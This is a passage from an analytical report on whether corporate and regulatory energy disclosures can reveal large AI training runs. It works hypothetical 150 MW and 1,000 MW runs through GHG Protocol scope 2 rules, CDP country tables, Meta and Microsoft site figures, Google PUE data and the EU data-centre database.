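The regional electricity figures would help distinguish the two, because consumption would be 324 GWh lower in one region and higher in the other. But a regional average hides large differences between countries. Meta's figures imply emissions of 0.011 t/MWh at Luleå in Sweden and 0.566 t/MWh at Kansas City, Missouri. The smaller run would produce about 3,700 tonnes in Luleå and 183,000 tonnes in Kansas City, so on a very clean grid it would add little even to location-based emissions.

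### The proposed hourly rules

GHG Protocol's draft revision of its scope 2 guidance would make both market-based and location-based figures depend on when electricity is used. Under the current rules, a company can match night-time consumption with certificates from solar farms. The draft would require large organisations to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and to use certificates from generators that could plausibly supply them with electricity. For location-based emissions, companies would have to use the most precise grid emission factor that is free, public and from a credible source. They would choose the most local factor first, and then prefer hourly factors to monthly ones, according to *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol Opens Two Public Consultations* by CEBA, an association of corporate energy buyers.

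Hourly matching would make it harder to report zero market-based emissions for a training run, because the run continues through the night. Suppose the smaller run's owner relies on solar power that covers the full 150 MW for ten hours a day. Over 90 days, the run would use 189 GWh during the other fourteen hours, which at a residual intensity of 0.42 t/MWh would produce about 79,000 tonnes of emissions. Annual matching would let the owner buy surplus daytime certificates and report zero. Under hourly matching, the owner could still report zero with enough nuclear, geothermal or stored power.

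GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 22% of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly matching proposal supported it, while 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies, 12% supported it and 82% gave it little or no support. Companies made up nearly half of the sample, but support was also low among the other respondents, at a little under a third. Among data and software providers, who could expect new business from the change, 81% were in favour.

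Most supporters said annual matching lets companies claim power they could not have used, such as solar power at night. They also expected hourly rules to steer money towards storage and clean plants that run at all hours. Most opponents said a mandatory rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy and cost too much to administer. Moving from monthly to hourly data increases the readings per site from 12 to 8,760 a year. Many respondents also said public hourly grid factors don't exist in much of the world.

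This dispute stems from a disagreement over what the market-based figure is for. Many opponents of hourly matching say that the figure records purchases rather than physical use, so the timing doesn't matter. That view is consistent, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how a company's operations affect the grid. Opponents are also right that nobody can trace electricity through a shared grid, even hour by hour, but hourly matching would still rule out physically impossible claims. The cost argument is strongest for companies with thousands of small sites and weakest for hyperscalers, whose largest data centres almost certainly have hourly meters already.

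No hourly requirement was in force in late 2026. In July, GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of settling on one. GHG Protocol had originally planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that after the consultation the protocol's chief executive declined to give a timeline for the scope 2 changes. A draft merging the protocol's corporate rules with the international standard ISO 14064-1 is due for consultation in the second quarter of 2027.

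Even a strict final rule might take years to fully affect the published figures, because the draft includes a "legacy clause" that would keep existing long-term contracts eligible. Hyperscalers have many such contracts.

### Would hourly load become public?

The GHG Protocol's proposal would probably not make companies' hourly electricity consumption public. It treats hourly consumption as an input to the calculation and doesn't mention any duty to publish it, so a company could still report a single annual total in tonnes. In the consultation, a few respondents suggested that companies disclose whether they had used metered hourly data, modelled hourly data or flat averages. Readers could then judge the quality of the data without seeing the hourly load.

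Companies might not use hourly meter readings at all, because the draft allows a load profile where hourly data is unavailable. A load profile is a standard curve that spreads monthly or annual consumption over the hours. The consultancy Baringa lists data centres among the facility types that could have their own curve, with a flat average as the last resort. Spreading the smaller run's annual electricity evenly would turn 150 MW for 90 days into 37 MW all year. Even if the hourly figures were later published, they would not show the 90-day period of high demand, which is the run's most recognisable feature.

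If a company uses hourly grid factors and publishes both MWh and tonnes for a site, the figures could still give a faint clue about when the site used power. Suppose a grid's intensity is 0.45 t/MWh for 90 winter days and 0.35 for the rest of the year. A site drawing a steady 100 MW would average 0.375 t/MWh. If the smaller run takes place in those 90 days, the average rises to 0.395. This suggests that the site used more power in winter, but many other patterns of use would produce the same average.

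Rules from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses corporate climate targets, may produce some hourly disclosure sooner. Trellis reports that the SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). A company could meet that kind of requirement by publishing a percentage, without disclosing its load.

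### Google's hourly percentages

Google already publishes a percentage of this kind. For each hour in each grid region, it adds the carbon-free electricity it has under contract, up to its own load, to the carbon-free share of the rest of the electricity it draws from the grid. It then divides the year's total by its electricity use for the year. Google reports that the company-wide figure rose from 64% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. There are also averages for individual grid regions, and S&P Global charts the 2025 figures for US regions with Google data centres.

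A run changes a region's carbon-free percentage more than it changes the company's total electricity use. If Google used a steady 500 MW in a region, with 400 MW of constant carbon-free supply under contract and the rest from a grid that is 30% carbon-free, its score there would be (400 + 30) ÷ 500, or 86%. The smaller run would lower the score to 73% while it lasted, and the score for the whole year to about 82%.

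A drop of four points would be noticeable but hard to interpret, because less wind, a delayed power project or ordinary growth could also cause it. To calculate the load from the drop, an outsider would need Google's contracted supply and the grid mix for every hour, and even then the annual score would not show when the load rose.

The certificates behind the percentages are more detailed. Trellis reports that in 2025 Google began using hourly certificates, known as granular certificates, to support its clean-energy claims. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's plans to expand their use. Each certificate records when and where the electricity was generated, not when a data centre used it. But if a registry published how many certificates Google had claimed for each hour, readers could work out a minimum for its load, provided Google claimed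 no more than it consumed. For example, claims of 400 MWh in a region for every hour of a month would mean that Google had used at least 400 MW there throughout the month. The smaller run would not change the number of certificates if it used power beyond the contracted supply.

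## CDP responses and country-level figures

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies through a yearly questionnaire, which includes a question on how much electricity a company used in each country. Country figures are more detailed than totals for a whole company or world region. Where a company has only one large data centre in a country, the country figure is close to that site's electricity use.

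### Who answers and who can read the answers

Companies respond to CDP voluntarily, largely because investors and big customers ask them to. According to CDP Turkey's *CDP 2025 Scoring Results and A List Announced*, 640 investors with more than $127 trillion in assets requested data through CDP in 2025. CDP says more than 22,100 companies responded that year. It scored nearly 20,000 of them and put 899 on its A List.

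CDP scores reflect how clearly a company reports its data, how well it understands its climate and water risks, and whether it is making progress, according to Context.ph's *Globe earns A- climate rating from global watchdog CDP* (2026). CDP publishes parent companies' scores, but they contain no energy data, such as how much electricity a company used.

The responses themselves are harder to get. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a CDP login could usually view about 20 of them. CDP has ended that arrangement and is working out a permanent one. Members of its investor, supply-chain and reporting schemes can get the 2025 responses through an account manager, and journalists can ask its media team. Companies that have answered before can get responses from 2023 and earlier. Everyone else needs a data licence, and CDP's access page doesn't list a price.

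In practice, outsiders depend on companies posting their CDP responses on their own websites. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have all done so. It is unclear whether Amazon responds to CDP, and a score alone would not make up for its missing electricity total.

The responses also appear late. Alphabet's *CDP Climate Change Response 2021* (2021) came out in July 2021, but Alphabet (2025) dates its 2025 response to November. Meta's *2023 CDP Climate Change Response* (2024) covers calendar year 2022. Meta seems to have written it in 2023, because the response uses that year's first-quarter results as its financial benchmark, but the published copy is marked 2024.

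Microsoft takes even longer to report. Its *2024 CDP Corporate Questionnaire* (2024) covers the year to June 2023. Its *2025 CDP Corporate Questionnaire* (2025) almost certainly covers the year to June 2024, because the renewable electricity it lists adds up to 29.26 TWh, which is close to the 29.83 TWh Microsoft used that year and well below the 37.03 TWh it used the next.

| Company | Response | Period covered | Date | Days after the period ended |
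|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2021 | Calendar year 2020 | July 2021 | 182–212 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | Calendar year 2024 | November 2025 | 305–334 |
| Meta | 2023 | Calendar year 2022 | 2024 | At least 366 |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Year to June 2023 | 15 October 2024 | 473 |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Year to June 2024 | 25 October 2025 | 482 |

In the table, Alphabet's responses are assumed to cover the previous calendar year. At Microsoft's latest interval, the wait for a 90-day run within one reporting year is 482 to 757 days, or about 16 to 25 months.

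Meta's 2023 response may be the last it has made public. *2025 Proxy Memo* (2025), addressed to Meta's shareholders, criticises the company for not having disclosed a breakdown of its renewable certificate purchases since 2022. The CDP response includes a table with that breakdown.

### What the questionnaire asks about energy

The 2023 questionnaire first asked for a company's total energy use in MWh. Question C8.2g then asked for "a breakdown by country/area of your non-fuel energy consumption" for the same year. For each country, the company entered purchased and self-generated electricity separately, and did the same for heat, steam and cooling. The form had no fields for a breakdown by month, site or use, so each figure combines data centres, offices and anything else the company ran in that country.

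In 2024 CDP introduced a single corporate questionnaire and renumbered the questions. The energy total is now question 7.30.1, consumption by country is 7.30.16, and renewable purchases by country are 7.30.17.

Microsoft's two responses skip from question 7.30.9 to 7.30.17, so they don't give electricity consumption by country. They also lack a table of emissions by country, which could have been used to estimate that consumption roughly. In the 2024 response, Microsoft declined to give its facilities' locations, calling them "confidential data". Its own fact sheet now lists data-centre electricity by location (Microsoft, 2026).

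The country labels in Microsoft's table of renewable purchases are misleading because they stand for whole regions. In the 2025 response, the three rows for the Netherlands add up to 8.22 TWh, but Microsoft explains in the comments that it picked the Netherlands from the form's menu to represent all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Likewise, India stands for Asia Pacific, the United States for North America and Brazil for Latin America.

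When the rows are read as regions, they closely match where Microsoft used its electricity. Purchases equal consumption to within rounding in North America, at 16.60 TWh, and also match in Latin America, at 0.59 TWh. They fall slightly short of consumption in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and about half a TWh short in Asia. None of this was new, since Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) had already given electricity consumption by region.

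### One large site in one country

Meta did fill in CDP's country table for 2022. It had one named data centre in each of Ireland, Sweden and Denmark that year and also publishes electricity use by site, so readers can check how closely the country and site figures agree. The comparison table also includes the United States and Meta's largest site there.

| Country, 2022 | Electricity bought (MWh) | Largest site (MWh) | Site's share | Smaller run vs country | Larger run vs country |
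|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 692,089 | Clonee, 668,290 | 96.6% | 47% | 3.1 times |
| Sweden | 269,923 | Luleå, 267,471 | 99.1% | 120% | 8.0 times |
| Denmark | 520,072 | Odense, 517,718 | 99.5% | 62% | 4.2 times |
| United States | 9,805,109 | Altoona, 1,043,606 | 10.6% | 3.3% | 22% |

In Sweden and Denmark, Meta's country figure is within 1% of its site figure. The gap in Ireland is wider, at 23,799 MWh, probably because Meta has large offices in Dublin.

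An outsider could have estimated Clonee's electricity use fairly accurately without the site figure. Meta bought between 12 and 29 GWh each in Britain, Germany and France, where it names no data centre. Subtracting 0 to 30 GWh for offices from Meta's Irish total gives 662 to 692 GWh for Clonee, and the actual figure was 668 GWh. That 30 GWh range is less than a tenth of the electricity used in the smaller example run.

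The table of renewable purchases comes even closer to the consumption of individual data centres. It includes one Irish supply contract for 668,245 MWh, 45 MWh less than Clonee used, and a Swedish one for 267,385 MWh, 86 MWh less than Luleå used. Meta evidently bought power for those data centres separately from its offices and matched nearly every MWh. In Denmark, several purchases add up to the country total of 520,073 MWh, but they don't separate Odense from the rest.

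Attributing a country-level figure to a single site requires knowing that the company has only one large site in that country. If Meta had rented a second data centre in Ireland, the Irish figure would have included both, and a reader who didn't know about the second would have attributed the whole figure to Clonee.

### The example runs in the country figures

Country figures can rule out locations for a run. Meta bought 270 GWh in Sweden in 2022, less than the 324 GWh that the smaller run needs, so it could not have carried out the whole run there. Its purchases in the countries not in the table total only 215 GWh, which rules out each of those too. That leaves the United States, Ireland and Denmark for the smaller run. Meta bought enough electricity for the larger run only in the United States.

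This reasoning covers only machines that Meta operated itself, and it assumes that the run stayed in one country.

The test is hypothetical for 2022, when training runs were much smaller. A 90-day run at the 19 MW that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4 would use about 41 GWh. That is 6% of the electricity Meta used in Ireland and 0.4% of what it used in the United States.

Whether anyone would notice a run that did fit depends on how much the country's figure normally changes from year to year. Meta's site figures are a good stand-in because they make up nearly all of Meta's total for each European country. Between 2020 and 2024, the largest year-to-year change was 158 GWh at Odense and 117 GWh at Luleå. An extra 324 GWh at either site would have been more than twice either change.

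Electricity use at Meta's Clonee data centre rose by 34 GWh in 2022 and by 286 GWh in 2023, the second increase being nearly as much as the smaller run uses. Meta could have produced that increase just by filling new server halls with ordinary work, yet someone looking for a training run might have flagged it.

A rise would be even harder to interpret in the United States. Meta's American figure for 2022 combines thirteen named data-centre sites with leased data centres and offices. The combined use of the thirteen sites rose by 1.89 TWh from 2021, which is almost six times the electricity of the smaller run and nearly as much as that of the larger one. The United States also has the largest AI sites, including New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, so the country where national figures are least useful is also the most likely location for the biggest runs.

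### What CDP adds to the companies' own reports

Much of a CDP response repeats figures from elsewhere. Meta's total for 2022 is 11,508,131 MWh in both its CDP response and its own data tables. Meta's site figures for the three European data centres are more exact than the country figures.

The country table does, however, help locate Meta's leased data centres. Meta's site table gives only a worldwide total for these, 1.11 TWh in 2022. According to the country table, everything Meta ran outside the United States, apart from Clonee, Luleå and Odense, used only 244 GWh. Even if leased data centres used all of that and offices used none, at least 862 GWh of the leased total, or 78%, must have been used in the United States.

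That information would be more valuable now. Meta's leased data centres used 3.07 TWh in 2024, more than nine times the electricity of the smaller run, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a country table for any year after 2022.

CDP also asks how much fuel a company burns to generate its own electricity. In its 2025 response, Microsoft reported burning 126,903 MWh of fuel, nearly all of it oil. Excluding solar, it generated 44,416 MWh of electricity, an efficiency of 35%. At that efficiency, the smaller run would need about 926,000 MWh of fuel, more than seven times what Microsoft burned for electricity worldwide. A run powered by the company's own turbines would therefore stand out in the fuel figure, as it would in scope 1 emissions, but the figure would not show which site burned the fuel or in which months.

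## Site-by-site tables from Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta both publish electricity use by site, so readers don't have to guess which data centres a country or regional total includes. Meta's figures go back to 2020. Microsoft first published electricity use by location in July 2026, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*.

### What Microsoft's table covers

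Microsoft lists 29 locations for the year to June 2025. Each is a city or regional cluster rather than a building, so one line can combine several data centres. The largest location is Boydton, Virginia, at 3.11 TWh, and the smallest is Querétaro, Mexico, at 6 GWh.

The table includes only data centres that Microsoft owns and runs. Its lines add up to 15.93 TWh, or 43% of the company's electricity. That share could shrink, because leasing is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). The other 21.1 TWh must have been used mostly by leased data centres, along with offices and a few very small locations. It averages about 2,400 MW over the year, so either example run could have taken place at those sites without affecting any line of the table.

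The table's coverage also varies by region. The American locations account for 56% of Microsoft's electricity in North America, the European ones for 36% of the total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and those in Asia Pacific for 13% of the Asian total. In Latin America, where the smaller run would be easiest to see in the regional figure, the table covers at most 1% of the electricity.

Microsoft also leaves out the electricity used to test new data centres before they go into normal service (commissioning), and doesn't say how much that is. Deloitte's review doesn't cover the table, and Microsoft estimates some of the values from a site's capacity in MW without marking which ones.

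### The example runs at Microsoft's locations

Dividing a yearly total in MWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power. The table shows this average for six of the locations and compares each with the example runs.

| Location | Electricity (GWh) | Average power (MW) | Smaller run as share of total | Larger run as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 355 | 10% | 69% |
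| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152 | 246 | 15% | 100.4% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 164 | 22% | 150% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 149 | 25% | 165% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 109 | 34% | 226% |
| Singapore | 339 | 39 | 96% | 637% |

These shares are far larger than the smaller run's 0.9% share of Microsoft's company-wide total. Seventeen of the 29 locations used less than 324 GWh, so none of those could have hosted all of the smaller run that year, unless Microsoft had counted part of the run's electricity as commissioning.

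The larger run would use more electricity than any location except Boydton used in the whole year. Des Moines falls short by less than 8 GWh, which could be a small error in the data, but even then it would have had to stand almost idle for the other nine months. Boydton used enough electricity over the year, but it would have had to draw 1,000 MW for 90 days and then average only 145 MW for the rest of the year, which would be a very odd way to run a large cloud site.

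The smaller run is more realistic at Boydton. The site's other work would have averaged 318 MW, and the total load during the run would have been about 468 MW. The published figure would still be 355 MW, a level the site might never have held for long.

A reader can't yet tell whether any Microsoft location used more electricity than usual, because there is no earlier table for comparison. Even with one, growth will complicate the comparison. If Boydton's electricity use grows by 24% in a year, as the whole company's did, it will rise by about 750 GWh, more than twice what the smaller run used.

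### Meta's five years of site figures

Meta names 18 data-centre sites in its table for 2024. Together they used 14.89 TWh, or 81% of the company's electricity, nearly twice the share covered by Microsoft's table. Meta lists every data centre it owns once the site is online, however little electricity it uses. Kansas City and Mesa, for example, appeared in 2024 at under 25 GWh each.

Meta reports the rest of its data-centre electricity in two lines. One is 3.07 TWh for leased data centres worldwide, an average of about 350 MW. The other covers warehouses, network equipment and co-location space that used less than 100 GWh each. That line totals 102 GWh, so it could not include either example run.

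By the reported figures, only the leased line could contain the larger run, because no named site used as much as 2,160 GWh. The smaller run would fit in any named site except Kansas City and Mesa.

The leased figure is also hard to compare between years. It nearly doubled in 2023, from 1.11 to 2.19 TWh, and that year Meta moved emissions from overhead electricity at leased data centres into scope 2. If Meta moved the electricity as well, and the leased sites had a PUE of 1.4, overhead would make up about 620 GWh of the 2023 figure, more than half the rise. The same document's method notes still place leased overhead in scope 3, so it is unclear which rule Meta applied.

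Ernst & Young reviewed Meta's company-wide emissions for 2024, including location-based scope 2 emissions of 5.97 million tonnes. Meta calculates that figure from electricity use at each site, so the review offers some indirect support for the site figures, although errors at two sites could cancel out in the total.

### Rises as large as a training run

Since 2020, there have been six cases of an individual Meta site's energy use rising by at least 324 GWh in a year. Any of these increases could be mistaken for the energy used by the smaller run.

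| Site | Year | Increase (GWh) | Change the year after (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton Springs, Georgia | 2022 | 421 | +332 |
| Stanton Springs, Georgia | 2023 | 332 | +216 |
| Prineville, Oregon | 2023 | 393 | +353 |
| Prineville, Oregon | 2024 | 353 | |
| Altoona, Iowa | 2024 | 342 | |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | 2024 | 328 | |

The 2022 increase at Stanton Springs is certainly a false alarm. Meta (2025) reports in an engineering article that its AI clusters had about 4,000 GPUs when it began training large language models in 2022. Even if each GPU drew 700 W, as the later H100 does, 4,000 would need 2.8 MW. If GPUs took 40% of the site's power, the site would need 7 MW, and a 90-day run would use about 15 GWh. At least 400 GWh of the increase must have had another cause.

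Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, would have used about 48 GWh if it ran for 90 days at the 22 MW that Epoch AI estimates. Meta published electricity figures for 16 named sites for both 2023 and 2024, and use at 14 of them changed by more than 48 GWh between the two years. Someone who knew that the training had taken place could not have identified the site from these figures.

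### What lay behind the 2024 changes

The largest percentage rises in 2024 were at two new sites. Gallatin, Tennessee, went from 117 to 360 GWh, and DeKalb, Illinois, from 139 to 372 GWh. Meta's tables don't include a reason for either rise, but both sites were probably just filling up with servers. Older sites grew in much the same way soon after opening. Huntsville, Alabama, used 85 GWh in 2021, 369 GWh in 2022 and 614 GWh in 2023.

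New data centres also drove another 35% rise in Meta's overall electricity use in 2025, according to *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026). That implies an increase of about 6.4 TWh, nearly three times what the larger run would use, to a total of about 24.9 TWh.

By contrast, electricity use at New Albany, Ohio, fell in 2024, from 793 to 521 GWh, possibly because Meta was making room for AI. Meta's engineering article describes how the company emptied five working data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months". With the hardware and load factors that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, and Meta's PUE of 1.08, such a cluster would average about 150 MW, the same as the smaller example run. However, the article doesn't name the site, and the fall at New Albany could have had a different cause.

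Whether or not it happened there, this kind of conversion can lower a site's total in the same year that it hosts a large run. Suppose a site normally draws 90 MW, roughly New Albany's average in 2023. Emptying it for four months cuts its consumption by about 264 GWh. If the smaller run then replaces the normal load for 90 days, it uses 130 GWh more than that load would have. The year's total is still 134 GWh lower than normal, so a reader looking for a rise would miss the site.

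New Albany now hosts Meta's Prometheus cluster. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates the cluster's IT power at 471 MW in October 2026 and describes it as a patchwork of tents, co-location facilities and traditional data-centre buildings. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta planned it that way to build faster, and that in the second half of 2024 Meta leased more capacity in advance than any other hyperscaler, mostly in Ohio.

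Because of this mixture, if Meta keeps its table's current layout, a run that uses the whole Prometheus cluster would be split between the New Albany line and the worldwide line for leased sites, so neither line would show the run's full size.

Power plants built for particular data centres may provide another clue. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant specifically for Meta's data centres. Meta's table shows that the grid supplied more than 99% of its electricity every year from 2021 to 2024. At full output, a 200 MW plant would supply 1.75 TWh a year, or 7% of what Meta used in 2025. If Meta counted that power as off-grid, the grid's share would drop to about 93%. Readers would then know that a large private supply had started up, but not what the electricity was for.

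Water use doesn't reveal much about individual workloads either. New Albany withdrew 19% more water in 2024 even though its electricity use fell by a third. The link between water and electricity is even weaker in Microsoft's location table, where Dublin and Quincy, Washington, used similar amounts of electricity but Quincy withdrew about 70 times as much water. Cooling type and local climate affect water use far more than whether the servers are training a model.

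### Different loads with the same yearly total

Even a large, well-measured rise in electricity use at a named site does not show what caused it. Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW in its first year, or 876 GWh, and uses 1,200 GWh in the next. The extra 324 GWh could come from any of the loads in this table. The last column assumes that the loads running at the end of the second year continue through the third.

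| What is added in the second year | Extra power | Second-year total (GWh) | Third-year total (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90-day training run on otherwise idle machines | 150 MW for 90 days | 1,200 | 876 |
| Steady inference from 1 January | 37 MW all year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| A new building that opens on 1 July | 73 MW for six months | 1,200 | 1,519 |
| A new building that fills up evenly | 0 to 74 MW over the year | 1,200 | 1,524 |

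The third year is therefore more informative than the second, because a new building or a steady stream of users would not easily explain a total that jumps and then falls back. None of the Meta sites whose electricity use rose by 324 GWh or more in 2022 or 2023 fell back the next year. The 2025 site figures are needed to tell whether the three increases in 2024 were followed by a fall.

A fall would be suggestive but not conclusive, because closing a building or moving customers elsewhere could also cause one. The absence of a fall proves even less, because chips bought for a frontier run are seldom idle afterwards. As with company-wide totals, a run may also displace work that would have used almost as much electricity.

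Monthly figures would remove some of this uncertainty. The 90-day run would add 108 GWh in each of three months and nothing in the others, while steady inference would add 27 GWh every month. But a new building that opened for a single three-month job would still look the same as the run.

### How late the site figures appear

Microsoft published its location table at the same time as its company total, so the delay for a 90-day run within one reporting year is the same 12 to 21 months. It takes another year to see whether electricity use falls back. For a run in the year to June 2026, the electricity should appear in July 2027 and any fall in July 2028, roughly two to three years after the run.

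Meta has usually been quicker, but its reports are coming out later each year. It launched its report on 2023 in August 2024, its report on 2024 on 12 September 2025 (Meta, 2025), and its report on 2025 on 19 November 2026.

| Calendar year | Report published | Days after the year ended | Delay for a 90-day run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 August 2024 | 241 | 241–516 |
| 2024 | 12 September 2025 | 255 | 255–531 |
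| 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 323 | 323–598 |

Meta's delay was about 8 to 17 months for 2024 and about 11 to 20 months for 2025, close to Microsoft's. Meta was the last of the four hyperscalers to report in 2026, more than four months after Microsoft.

### Why a site's PUE doesn't give its load

Google and Amazon publish much less data on individual sites. Amazon's data tables contain no electricity figures, and Google doesn't appear to publish MWh by site. Google does give some ratios, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean electricity. That share doesn't show how much electricity the site uses, since it could be the same at 50 MW or 500 MW.

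PUE has the same limitation. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average of 1.09 across the company's data centres for 2025. A site has that PUE whether it draws 109 MW to run 100 MW of computers or 1,090 MW to run 1,000 MW.

Google has also published quarterly PUE figures for individual campuses. That is finer than a yearly total in one respect, since a 90-day run could fill almost exactly one quarter. The run might even change the ratio slightly, because some overhead, such as lighting and basic cooling, stays the same when the computers work harder:

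PUE = 1 + variable overhead per MW of computing + fixed overhead ÷ computing power

A hypothetical campus has 100 MW of computing, 5 MW of fixed overhead and another 0.05 MW of overhead for each MW of computing. It draws 110 MW in total, so its PUE is 1.10. The smaller run adds 150 MW, of which about 143 MW goes to computing, and the PUE drops to 1.07.

Working backwards from that drop to the computing load is much harder. An outsider would need both overhead values, which companies don't normally publish. Even with them, a PUE rounded to 1.07 could correspond to a computing load anywhere from 200 to 333 MW, a range almost as large as the run's power draw. A spell of cool weather could also lower the PUE by a similar amount with no change in the computing load.

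## The EU data-centre database: what is reported and what is published

The European Union collects energy figures for individual data centres, including many whose operators publish nothing themselves. The European Commission keeps the figures in a central database. The Commission and national authorities can see each site's annual energy use, while the public sees totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole.

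### The Directive and the Delegated Regulation

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish details of their sites, except details protected by trade-secret or confidentiality law. It also requires the Commission to run a European database, which is open to the public only in aggregated form.

Annex VII of the Directive lists what operators must disclose, including each site's name, owner, operator, municipality, floor area, installed power and data traffic. Operators must also disclose the site's performance over the last calendar year, such as its use of energy, water and renewable power.

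The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) contains the technical detail and applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. The smaller example run needs more than 300 times that, so any site that can host it is well above the threshold.

Operators had until 15 September 2024 to send in their first figures, for 2023. The deadline is now 15 May each year for the previous calendar year's figures. Operators report through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the EU database.

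Operators must report each data centre separately, even when several share a campus or one company runs several in the same country. This can be more detailed than Microsoft's location table, where one line may combine several data centres. But an operator may report a "group of structures" as a single data centre, so the detail depends partly on where the operator draws the boundary. If the smaller run were spread equally over four buildings reported separately, each report would include 81 GWh of its energy use.

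A data centre's operator is responsible for reporting. In a co-location building, the operator is normally the landlord, even though the tenants own the servers. The database should therefore include many of the leased European data centres that Microsoft leaves out of its own table, but under another company's name. The landlord may collect figures from its tenants anonymously, so even the Commission may not learn whose servers used the electricity.

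### What each site reports

The table lists the indicators that could help to identify a large training run.

| Indicator | Unit | Period | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | kWh | Calendar year | Upper limit on the size of a run |
| Energy used by computing equipment | kWh | Calendar year | The same limit, without cooling and losses |
| Energy from back-up generators | kWh | Calendar year | Sign of on-site generation |
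| Installed computing power | kW | Average over the year | Size of the cluster |
| Incoming and outgoing data | Exabytes | Calendar year | Weak clue to the type of work |
| Server capacity | Performance score | As of 31 December | Little use for GPUs |
| Start of operation | Year and month | Once | Dates a new site |

None of these indicators records a month's consumption, a customer or a type of workload. Operators must keep, for at least ten years, a record of which meters they used and where. But the regulation doesn't require them to submit the readings behind the annual totals.

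The figures for computing energy and installed power are useful in combination, because together they show how heavily a site used its equipment:

average utilisation = computing energy ÷ (installed computing power × hours in the year)

At a PUE of 1.2, the smaller run uses 270 GWh for computing. If average draw is three quarters of the peak, the run needs about 167 MW of installed equipment. If a site did nothing else all year, its operator would report a utilisation of about 18%, which would be unusual for a data centre.

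That clue can disappear because, if the amount of equipment changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average of installed power. The three sites below would all have the same reported computing energy, and the last two would be indistinguishable.

| Equipment and use | Computing energy (GWh) | Reported installed power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 167 MW installed all year, used only for the 90-day run | 270 | 167 |
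| 167 MW installed only for the 90 days of the run | 270 | 41 |
| 41 MW installed all year, in steady use | 270 | 41 |

The first site is also the least likely of the three, because such chips are seldom idle.

Reports from new sites can reveal more. A data centre that has operated for less than a year reports only for the period it was open and states that period. If a site opened on 3 October and immediately began the smaller run, its first report would give 324 GWh over 90 days. An official could divide the energy by the time to get an average load of 150 MW, but couldn't tell what the load was for, because a new site that went straight into steady inference could report the same figures.

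Of the reported figures, data traffic gives the best indication of what kind of work a data centre does. A training dataset of 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) takes up about 60 terabytes, or 0.00006 exabytes, at four bytes per token. A site that sends out an average of 100 gigabytes a second, as a video service might, moves about 3.2 exabytes a year. High energy use with very little traffic would therefore suggest heavy computing rather than video or file storage.

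Traffic data would not separate training from inference, because a chatbot's answers are mostly text and use little bandwidth. A training run split between sites could also produce a lot of traffic as the chips exchange results.

Officials may soon lose this indicator, because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March 2026, would delete all the traffic figures. The Commission's accompanying draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), explains that the new efficiency label would not use them and that parts of the industry had difficulty reporting them.

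The same draft annexes would extend another indicator, which currently covers energy from back-up generators, to energy from any non-renewable source on the site. This would make the indicator more useful because data centres around Dublin increasingly run on their own gas generators, according to *Copy, paste, govern*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. A run powered this way would appear in the site's report as a large amount of on-site generation.

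### Who can see the figures

The Commission has access to every site's report, and each member state has access to those from its own territory. The regulation gives no other government access to a site's report. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and the member state to keep information about individual sites confidential.

| Information | Commission and member state concerned | Public |
|---|---|---|
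| A site's name, operator and municipality | Yes | No |
| A site's energy, installed power and traffic | Yes | No |
| Number of reporting sites, by size | Yes | National and EU figures |
| Total energy, water and installed power | Yes | National and EU totals |
| Average PUE and other ratios | Yes | National and EU averages, also by type and size |

The public size categories are too broad to identify a site that could host a frontier run. The top category, "very large", starts at 10 MW of computing equipment, so it includes both a site with 11 MW and one with the 167 MW needed for the smaller run.

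Public totals can still rule out some locations. If a country's reporting sites together used less than 324 GWh in a year, none of them hosted all of the smaller run that year. Sites that failed to report could have hosted it.

National authorities and the Commission can apply this test to each site. They can also compare one year's report with the next, although a rise is as hard to explain as one in Meta's site table.

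### Working out a site's energy by subtraction

The regulation's one safeguard against exposing individual sites is that a country's average for a type or size of data centre is published only if the group contains at least three sites. This minimum doesn't apply to the national total for energy consumption, so individual sites in small countries are still exposed.

If only one data centre in a country reports, the national total is that site's consumption. If two report and one of the companies publishes its own figure, subtraction gives the other:

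unpublished sites' energy = national total − energy of the sites whose figures are public

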